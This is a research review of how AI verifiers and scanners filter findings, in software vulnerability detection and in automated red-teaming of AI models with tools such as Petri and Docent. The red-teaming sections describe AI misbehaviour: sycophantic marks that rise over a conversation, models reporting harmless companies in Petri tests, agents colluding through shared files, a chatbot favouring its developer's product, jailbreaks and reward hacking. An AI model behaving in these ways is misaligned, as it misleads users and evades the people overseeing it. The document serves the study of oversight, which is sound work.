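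Some types of flaw are much harder to reproduce than others. The tests confirmed 16 of 18 findings about access to files outside the permitted folders, but only 2 of 6 about exhausting a server's resources. Flaws that depend on exact timing, or on several services running together, are difficult to recreate in one container with a two-minute limit. OpenAnt keeps the findings it can't reproduce and treats them as plausible. If it rejected them by default, these types of flaw would look rarer in its reports than they are.

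### Testing what a filter discards

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, measured the losses that OpenAnt's evaluation leaves out. They gave AI agents the alerts from conventional scanners, which search code for suspicious patterns, and asked whether each alert was real. On a public benchmark of small Java programs, the scanners had flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced these false alarms to about 83.

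The same agent judged 1,411 programs with real flaws and dismissed 314 (22%). The counts by type below come from the published rates.

| Type of flaw | Programs with the flaw | Wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, where the program treats input as commands or code | 686 | 7 |
| Weak encryption | 130 | 98 |
| Weak hashing | 129 | 109 |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 83 | 64 |
| Cookie without its security setting | 36 | 18 |
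| All other types | 351 | 18 |

The four types in the middle rows account for 27% of the flaws and 92% of the losses. Xiong and Zhang found that the agent may dismiss alerts of these types as advice about good practice, or assume protections that don't exist. A verifier can follow and quote the path that an injection flaw leaves through the code. With weak encryption, it can quote the line that names the method, but it needs outside knowledge to see why the line is a problem.

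On this benchmark, the agent raised precision from about 52% to 93%, but precision does not measure how many real flaws were dismissed. The agent removed roughly four false alarms for each one, so using it to delete alerts automatically is worthwhile only if a missed flaw is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. Xiong and Zhang advise against automatic deletion.

The agent did much better on 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects. It removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of 28 real flaws. When the researchers stopped it from opening other files, it answered "unknown" on 26 alerts that it had previously judged correctly. The published percentages imply that 15 of these were real flaws. A pipeline that treated "unknown" as a rejection would have discarded more than half of the real flaws in the sample because the evidence was in another file.

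Choosing an agent by the share of false alarms it removes can mean losing most of the real flaws. The study's best removal rate on real Java alerts came from a GPT-5 agent, which removed 28 of 30 false alarms (93%) but also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. A DeepSeek agent using the same software removed only 12 of 31 false alarms but dismissed none of the 19 real flaws. The sample is small, and one of the researchers labelled most of these alerts alone.

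Filters that combine a model with conventional program analysis may lose fewer real bugs. In Evident, the system described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a model prepares the code for an analysis program called Eva. With GPT-5.5, Evident removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs, though with only 40 bugs, the true loss rate could still be as high as 7%. It also has a separate "unresolved" outcome, so a failed analysis doesn't have to count as a rejection. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, found that a combined method removed 94–98% of false alarms while keeping recall high.

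### A verifier that lost nothing on easy cases

Another verifier removed a third of the false alarms without losing any real flaws. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) had three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with a different role, review 262 short functions, of which 132 contained a flaw and 130 were corrected versions. The three reviewers caught every flaw but also flagged 119 of the corrected functions. A small local model, Qwen3-8B, then read the code and the three reports and gave a final verdict. This cut the false alarms to 78 and raised precision from 52.6% to 62.9%, while recall stayed at 100%.

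The test conditions favoured high recall. The functions came from a synthetic test suite and averaged 38.5 lines. Each was complete in a single file, so all the flaws were localised. The verifier was also lenient, since it still accepted 60% of the corrected functions. Its instructions did not tell it to reject by default, and if it gave no final verdict, the majority of the three reviewers decided.

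The false alarm rate after verification depended on how visible the correction was. For code that could crash by using a null pointer, the verifier wrongly confirmed a flaw in only 1 of 9 corrected functions, because the correction usually adds an explicit check that disproves the finding. For three other types of flaw, including using memory after releasing it, the verifier wrongly confirmed a flaw in all 25 corrected functions. Wang suggests that these corrections change the order of operations only slightly.

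### Removing the verifier: a pre-registered experiment

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested how an AI agent that looks for flaws in web applications behaves with its verifier switched off. Comparing the verifier's input and output wouldn't show this. Each of the agent's findings must cite recorded evidence, such as a quotation from the application's reply. A second model judges whether the evidence supports the finding, and ordinary code applies that verdict.

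The main study had 20 runs, ten with the verifier stage and ten without, on a practice application with deliberate flaws. Moutesidis fixed the measures, statistical tests and order of the runs in advance. The system rejected a median of two findings per run before the report with the stage on, and none with it off. Median precision was 0.471 with the stage and 0.353 without it (p = 0.0087).

Precision overlapped between the two groups, falling as low as 0.294 in a run with the stage and reaching 0.476 in a run without it. Some of the difference may also come from what the agents happened to find. Rejecting false findings can't explain why one type of flaw appeared in six of the ten reports with the stage but only three of the ten without it.

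The stage has two parts, a model verifier and a set of fixed acceptance rules. The rules can lower a finding's severity or mark it false, and they control how the system applies the verifier's verdicts. A second study of 40 runs on two applications switched the two parts on and off separately. Another Claude model then judged all 561 proposed findings without knowing which ones the system had rejected.

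| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median precision, first application | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| True findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| False findings removed | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Findings rejected by the verifier | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |

The fixed rules marked no findings false in 40 runs, so the model verifier did the filtering, apart from a few rejections by simple text checks that were always on. The rules still limited severity and kept a record of each verdict. Precision was lower with the rules alone than with neither the rules nor the verifier, but with only five runs per application in each group, this could easily be chance.

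With both the verifier and the rules on, the system still accepted 77% of the false findings. The published rates imply that it rejected 14 false findings and 5 true ones, while the verifier alone rejected 10 false and 1 true. On those counts, the full design is worthwhile only if missing a true flaw is less than 2.8 times as bad as reporting a false one. For the verifier alone, the limit is ten times. The difference between one and five rejected true findings could be chance, but the counts show little sign that adding the rules improved the filter.

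Moutesidis required in advance that the full design keep at least 90% of the true findings, with 95% confidence. The design kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but with so few findings the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so it failed the test. It may still keep more than 90%, but the study can't rule out a loss of one true finding in eight.

The quoting rule directly caused one of the five losses. The agent had demonstrated a real account takeover, but the system masked sensitive data in its records, including the text that identified the account. The verifier rejected the finding because it could not quote that text verbatim. A system could avoid this by letting the verifier read an unmasked copy and masking the text only in the report.

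Measuring recall against a fixed list of known flaws did not show the losses. Median recall was the same in all four groups, at 0.158 for the first application and 0.571 for the second. The list for the first application was incomplete, and a median can stay the same when a few runs lose a finding. Judging the rejected findings directly was a more sensitive test.

All the precision figures, and the counts of true and false findings, depend on the judgement of models from the same family as the agents. The planned human review hasn't happened yet. Both applications are practice targets. Nearly every finding on the second was true, so only the first could show a difference in precision. The agents could also read a setting that showed whether the verifier was on.

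An error in an earlier pilot shows why the human review matters. The model that judged the findings received only a summary of the evidence, so it marked findings as false when their proof was in another field. As a result, the full system appeared to be the worst of the five versions tested, until Moutesidis supplied all the evidence and it appeared to be the best.

### Rules that reject findings without judging them

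Other losses come from how a pipeline groups findings or reads verdicts. Scanners often combine similar findings into one alert to save time. If the verifier gives one verdict for the whole alert, rejecting a false finding also rejects any true ones grouped with it. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a web scanner that had grouped 91 findings into about 30 alerts. They compared one verdict per alert with a separate verdict for each finding. For the separate verdicts, a program resent the original request and showed the model the reply.

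With shared verdicts, the best setting removed 43% of the false findings, and the system then detected 51.7% of all the flaws in the test. With separate verdicts and a prompt describing where to look for evidence, those figures rose to 48% and 62.1%. Based on these percentages, shared verdicts appear to have removed 25 true findings and 9 false ones, while separate verdicts removed 16 true findings and 10 false ones. Separate verdicts are clearly better, but most of this scanner's findings were true to begin with, so even the better filter removed more true findings than false ones.

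Requiring a second tool to agree can also discard sound findings. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined twelve open-source tools that use language models to search for flaws. One of them, raptor, which Evron helps maintain, downgraded any finding that no engine other than the model supported, and marked it as clean, or as unverified if no other engine covered that type of flaw. The finding then appeared only in the run log, not in the graded results.

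The rule applied only to findings that the model stated with confidence. If the model called the same code "suspicious", the finding stayed in the results. So the rule could remove a correct finding that would have stayed if the model had hedged. Evron reproduced this behaviour in six complete runs.

Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 real flaws and a conventional scanner finds 40, including 32 that the model also found. Keeping only the flaws that both found leaves 32 and discards the 48 that only the model found, though such flaws are the main reason for using a model. Requiring the strict checker's agreement on numbers in AI-written papers would have had a similar effect. Evron recommends using agreement to rank findings, not to decide which ones to keep.

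Badly formatted replies caused rejections in three of the tools. One accepted a finding only if the verifier's reply began with "TRUE". Another turned any reply it couldn't read as structured data into an empty result, and a third looked for an answer line in a set format. In all three, the parser by default counted a reply that broke off early or used the wrong format as "no vulnerability", without assessing the evidence, even if the model had classified the flaw as real.

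Evron found these problems mainly by reading the tools' code and didn't measure how often they occur in practice. The maintainers of raptor have since fixed the problems found there, and the maintainers of the tool that required "TRUE" have also reported fixes.

### Reporting what the pipeline rejected

A report with no findings looks the same whether the code is clean or the pipeline rejected a real flaw. Evron calls a loss silent if neither the report nor the tool's official output files disclose it. A log message doesn't count as disclosure, because most readers never open the log, and a smaller total doesn't either, because it doesn't show what is missing. To disclose a loss, the tool must name the rejected item or give a count of rejections that a reader can connect to that item.

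Evron's remedy is to list every rejected finding in the report, with the reason. Errors, timeouts and unreadable replies go under "not analyzed", separate from findings that the verifier judged false. This doesn't require a more lenient verifier or a longer main list. A maintainer who knows that a check timed out can run it again, or pass the finding to a person, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest for uncertified numbers.

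The stated reason for a rejection has to be accurate. In Moutesidis's system, an agent noticed that one of its findings lacked proof and resubmitted it with proof. The program matched the title and address and discarded the new version as a duplicate. The log recorded a skipped duplicate, which looked like normal operation. Moutesidis changed the rule so that a repeated finding with new evidence goes through.

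With a list of rejected findings, a reviewer can also estimate recall. If the reviewer checked 30 of OpenAnt's 186 rejected findings at random and found none true, probably fewer than 10% of the 186 would be true. A purely random sample could still miss wrongly rejected findings concentrated in one type of flaw, like the weak encryption that Xiong and Zhang's agent dismissed, so the reviewer should include some findings of each type.

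## Automated red-teaming of AI models: Petri and transcript scanners

A reviewer can often check a reported software flaw by writing a test that triggers it, but checking whether a chatbot flattered its user requires reading the conversation. In red-teaming, developers try to make a model misbehave. They use language models to run the attacks, read the transcripts and pick out the ones a person should review.

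### What Petri's judge has to cite

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source red-teaming tool, in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* introduces the current version, a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A Petri audit has three steps.

1. A researcher supplies a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. One of the built-in seeds concerns flattery of a user during a manic episode.
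2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target uses, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. The default limit is 30 turns.
3. A judge model reads the transcript, including the branches that the auditor abandoned, and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions. One of them is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

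The original judge also returned quotations from the transcript, each with a short description, as Petri's *Scorer* explains. The current judge cites message numbers instead. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, every score above 1 comes with a justification that ties each claim to a numbered message, while a score of 1 needs no justification.

Neither guide mentions a program that checks the citations, or explains what happens if the judge gives a high score without citing anything. The original judge reads the transcript in XML, a structured text format, which according to Petri's *Scorers* makes citation extraction more reliable. That may prevent some miscopying, but it doesn't check that quotes match the transcript. Citing message numbers avoids miscopied text altogether, but the reader then has to find the relevant words in a message that may be long.

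The judge's scores let researchers sort the transcripts and read the most concerning ones first. This design doesn't reject findings by default, but a low score can have the same effect because researchers may never open that transcript.

A low score can also mean that the test failed. If the auditor sets up an incoherent scenario, or the target realises that it is in a test, good behaviour proves little. Petri therefore scores the audit as well as the target, and Meridian Labs advises checking the audit scores first. When a researcher runs the same seed several times, Petri reports the mean by default, which can hide a failure. Four runs that score 1 and one that scores 9 average only 2.6.

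Petri's *Scorer* warns that judges may interpret a custom dimension differently from its author, and it tells users to read a sample of transcripts alongside their scores. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judge models scored 362 transcripts for each target. The announcement doesn't compare those scores with human labels. It cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which seeds the researchers chose.

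*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement among three other judge models scoring the same audits. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts almost identically, while MiniMax M2.5 agreed less with both. This agreement is some evidence that the scores aren't just noise, but judges also agree when they overlook the same failure.

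### Refusals that counted as successful attacks

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, comes closer to a yes-or-no verifier. A user describes a behaviour, and a judge model searches the logs of AI agents for it. In Transluce's default format, the judge writes an explanation with citations and labels each run "match" or "no match". Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges* states that the judge must cite the transcript wherever the format asks for citations. (Transluce now recommends letting a plugin write the search instructions instead of writing them by hand.)

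Docent's two labels, like VALID and INVALID in the coding-agent study, don't let the judge express uncertainty, but users can add a third. Docent also separates technical failures from judgments by returning a failure instead of a label when a judge call breaks down.

Searching for telltale words without judging their meaning produces many false reports. Noumi and colleagues ran a red-teaming program that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. When they read the replies, they found that most were refusals that the scorer had counted as successes because they repeated the harmful phrase.

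Checking that the quote appears in the reply wouldn't have helped, because the phrase was there. To reject such a finding, a verifier has to read the whole sentence, such as "I won't explain how to get into a neighbour's email account", and judge whether it supports the finding.

Word searches also miss relevant cases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases of agents refusing a task, but reading the logs turned up clear refusals that used none of these words.

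Noumi and colleagues recommend passing the scorer's positives to a second judge. Their calculation combines the scorer described at the beginning, which has 14% precision, with a second judge that has 85% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. It assumes the judge's errors are independent of the scorer's.

| Of 1,000 attempted attacks | Genuine successes | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
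| All attempts | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Accepted by the scorer | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Also accepted by the second judge | 38 | 29 | 57% |

On these figures, the second judge removes about 256 false reports and 7 genuine ones, so it is worth using unless a missed jailbreak is more than about 38 times as bad as a false report. But Noumi and colleagues assumed the error rates of both stages, which they call "illustrative, not measured". They have no labelled data from real targets, and their product doesn't yet use a separate model as the second judge. The miscounted refusals did happen, but the 57% is calculated from the assumed rates. It would be lower if both stages tended to make the same mistakes, as two prompts to the same model probably would.

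### Scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw

Measured error rates are available for a related task, finding faulty tests. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from AISI, used Inspect Scout, a library for running scanners. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes scanners as functions that turn part of a transcript into a readable result. A scanner can be a simple word search or, as in the 2026 study, a language model with a prompt.

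The scanners looked for four flaws: the agent has access to the answer, a tool it needs fails, the answer is easy to guess, or the instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether the agent passes), and a rating of 2 or more counted as a flag. People then reviewed 742 test transcripts. The last column of the table shows discrimination, estimated with the equal-variance model used for the legal citations.

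| Flaw | Scanner | Faulty transcripts flagged (recall) | Sound transcripts flagged | Precision | Estimated discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% | 1.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 37% | 1.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 31% | 1.1 |
| Guessable answer | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 62% | 2.6 |
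| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 69% | 1.4 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 16% | 1.9 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 12% | 0.5 |

For the first two flaws, the models seem about equally good at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones and differ mostly in how readily they flag them. GPT-5.4 is clearly better at telling the two apart for guessable answers and tool failures, but the tool-failure figures are very uncertain because the reviewers confirmed only ten cases.

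The scanners cite messages in their explanations, and in some cases those messages are enough to establish the flaw. In one task, an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels on two lines in the resulting graph. Claude cited the messages in which the agent opened the plotting script, where the labels were written out. The agent never ran the scripts, and the human reviewer agreed that the flaw was serious.

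Other citations were accurate but irrelevant. In a simulated customer-service conversation, one side asked which order contained a tablet, and the other gave the order number. GPT-5.4 cited that message as a leaked answer and gave it a 3. Claude classified it as part of an ordinary customer-service exchange, and the human reviewer gave it a 0.

Requiring both models to agree improved precision but discarded many real flaws. When a flag from either model was enough, the scanners caught 61% of the unclear answer formats at 30% precision. When the researchers averaged the two ratings and rounded down, precision rose to 40% but recall fell to 15%. For access to the answer, the same change raised precision from 37% to 64% and lowered recall from 75% to 39%.

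### Flaws that leave nothing in the transcript

These recall figures cover only flaws that a transcript could reveal. Mohl and colleagues started from a published checklist of 30 criteria for sound tests and kept a criterion only if a violation could appear in a transcript and a scanner or a person could confirm it there. They excluded eight criteria, including whether the test's set-up changes over time, whether it comes with a program that can solve every task, and whether its scoring recognises every valid final state of a database.

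Some flaws could appear in a transcript but often don't. To create practice cases, the researchers gave agents the correct solution in a hidden instruction and told them not to mention it. All these runs were contaminated, but the transcripts rarely showed it clearly. Many agents did the task honestly anyway, and some failed it with a solution of their own. When the researchers told agents to announce that they knew the answer, or to search for it online, the scanners flagged almost every case. A test that used only those obvious cases would have greatly overstated recall.

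The threshold for a flag also works like a mild form of default rejection. People checked 298 practice transcripts for access to the answer and found at least potential evidence in 63. Only 32 of these were clear violations. The other 31 were inconclusive and counted as negatives.

### Flattery that grows over twenty turns

Flattery can be a diffuse failure. In an invented example, a user shares the first chapter of a novel and asks for a mark out of ten. The model gives it 6 and names two weaknesses. The user is disappointed, talks about the years spent on the book, and asks again at turns 8, 14 and 20. The model gives 7, then 8, then 9, and mentions the weaknesses less each time, although the chapter hasn't changed.

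The failure is that the mark rose while the chapter stayed the same. No reply is objectionable when read alone, because a chapter can deserve a 9 and it isn't wrong to be kind to a disappointed writer. If a finder reports sycophancy and quotes the last reply, a verifier that needs one decisive passage would correctly judge the quotation insufficient, and default rejection would then remove a true finding.

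Quoting both the 6 and the 9 is better but still isn't proof, because the user might have sent an improved draft between the two marks. The reversed default that suits omissions from clinical notes would work here too. The verifier would accept a finding that cites both marks unless someone can quote a revision that explains the change.

Scoring each reply separately and combining the scores wouldn't solve the problem. If every reply looks only slightly flattering and scores 2 out of 10, both the average and the maximum are 2, even though a judge that reads all twenty turns might reasonably give the conversation a 7. Petri's judge scores whole transcripts, so it could give this one a high score and cite all four marks in its justification.

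The evidence on sycophancy judges mostly concerns easier cases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared an AI judge with human raters on 73 individual responses. The judge raised no false alarms but missed 3 of the 9 responses that people considered sycophantic. With only nine cases, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 70%. The human raters also agreed little about the degree of sycophancy (average kappa 0.21 on a five-point scale). They would probably disagree more about a slow drift from tact into flattery.

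Anthropic's own tests with Petri include a simpler case in which a judge would need to quote two passages. The researchers placed models as agents in fictional companies and hid evidence of supposed wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company even when the act was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The model's report could look responsible when quoted alone, so to show the mistake, a judge would also have to quote the file that describes what the company did.

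### Claims that depend on interpretation

Citing several passages doesn't help if people disagree about what the passages imply. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in conversations between customers and call centres. Their company, Cresta, sells a tool that answers questions such as why customers chose a particular insurance plan. Most of its answers are interpretations that no customer stated outright.

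One claim is "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". The customer confirms in one message that they want to use a specific dentist, and in another asks to go ahead with the change. Neither message gives a reason for the choice, but together they make the claim reasonable.

When two annotators judged such claims without guidance, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.28. The researchers then wrote a procedure that splits each claim into parts.

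1. Concrete words, such as "dentist", need an explicit mention or reference in the conversation.
2. Descriptive words, such as "specific", and words about feelings or choices can rest on evidence that the conversation merely implies.
3. The relation between the parts, such as a customer choosing a plan because of its dentist coverage, needs its own check.

Agreement rose to 0.58, and reached 0.82 only after the researchers discussed the disagreements and removed the ambiguous claims, of which they listed 31 about sentiment and 53 about relations. For example, a customer wrote of being "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, and the annotators couldn't agree whether this showed frustration.

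OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 17 language models, with an F1 of 0.86 at finding unsupported claims. That score covers the 410 claims on which people could agree, so it is weak evidence of how well the models judge the interpretive claims that a quoting rule is most likely to reject. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

Splitting the claim into parts did not help every model. With the step-by-step procedure in the prompt, o1's score rose from 0.80 to 0.86 and GPT-4o's from 0.76 to 0.84, but Claude Sonnet 3.7's fell from 0.83 to 0.73. The researchers had adjusted the prompt only for o1. A team that wants its verifier to combine several passages should therefore test the instructions on the model it will use.

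Red-teaming verifiers could adapt this procedure by setting a different standard of evidence for each part of a finding. For example, the claim "The model raised its mark from 6 to 9" needs exact citations, while "It did so to please the user" is an inference. A verifier could accept the first claim and label the second as uncertain instead of rejecting both.

### Patterns that no single transcript shows

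Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals found in one message, in one transcript and across a population of transcripts. Even an accurate scanner can't detect the third kind if it reads one transcript at a time.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 200 users ask a chatbot to choose between two equally good products, one of which its developer makes. The chatbot recommends the developer's product 140 times and gives sensible reasons each time. An unbiased chatbot would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million such tests. But each transcript on its own contains only a reasonable recommendation, so a verifier that requires a quotation would reject all 140 reports of bias. To catch this kind of bias, a pipeline needs a way to submit the count itself as evidence.

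Cooperation between AI agents may be hard to see for the same reason. The seeds Anthropic added in Petri 2.0 include scenarios about collusion among several agents. If one agent leaves a file and another later uses it, each log may show only routine work. A judge would need both logs, in chronological order, to see that the first agent had helped the second break a rule. This is inferred from how such logs work rather than measured, but it suggests linking logs by shared files and messages before scanning them.

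### Reading a sample of the rejections

A team that estimates recall from a sample of rejections has to weight the results, because people usually read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest.

Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People read 50 of the flagged ones and find 30 real failures. They also read 50 of the 900 unflagged ones and find 3.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
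|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 900 |
| Read by people | 50 | 50 |
| Real failures found | 30 | 3 |
| Transcripts that each reading represents | 2 | 18 |
| Estimated real failures in total | 60 | 54 |

In the transcripts that people read, the scanner caught 30 of 33 failures, or 91%. After weighting, it caught an estimated 60 of 114, or 53%. That estimate relies on only three missed failures, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 84%, but the 91% is clearly misleading.

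This correction made a large difference in Mohl and colleagues' study. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 (70%) of the 20 transcripts they read that had an unclear answer format. After weighting, its recall was only 25% (95% interval 13% to 51%), because the six misses represented many unread transcripts.

They also calculated how many transcripts people must read before a clean result means much. Let p be the highest acceptable share of faulty transcripts, and s the share of faulty transcripts that a reader recognises. If readers find no faults, and every apparent fault gets a second check, the number they need for 95% confidence is

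n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·s)

Readers who recognise every fault would have to read 59 transcripts to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. Readers who recognise 80% of faults would need 74, and readers who recognise half would need 119. Diffuse failures are harder to rule out because they may be both rare and easy to overlook. If 1% of the rejected transcripts contain one, readers who notice half of them would need to read 598 transcripts.

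Many validation samples are far too small for this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had people check three judges without seeing their verdicts, which is good practice. For each judge, they read four audits with positive verdicts, three with negative verdicts and three with borderline ones. Even if all three negative verdicts were right, up to 63% of that judge's negative verdicts could be wrong. The study fairly describes the check as a way to catch serious miscalibration.

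*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, reports a larger check, on a random 20% of its automated verdicts. A reader confirmed 261 of 272, and the other 11 were off by one step in severity, with the judges erring on the strict side. But the reader compared each item with the recorded verdict, which may have encouraged agreement. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could also see the scanners' output in the test set. Hiding the verdict removes this influence, but reviewers may then miss flaws that the scanner would have flagged.

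A team looking for diffuse failures could combine such a sample with whole-transcript scores, keeping the score for every transcript even if the verifier rejected all the findings quoted from it. Readers would start with transcripts that have a high score but no accepted finding, since the judge has flagged something there that no quotation could prove. They would also read a random sample of the others, in case the judge missed a failure.

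Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, to cover more in the same time. In the novel example, someone who read only the beginning and end would see the marks of 6 and 9 and would know to look for a new draft in between.
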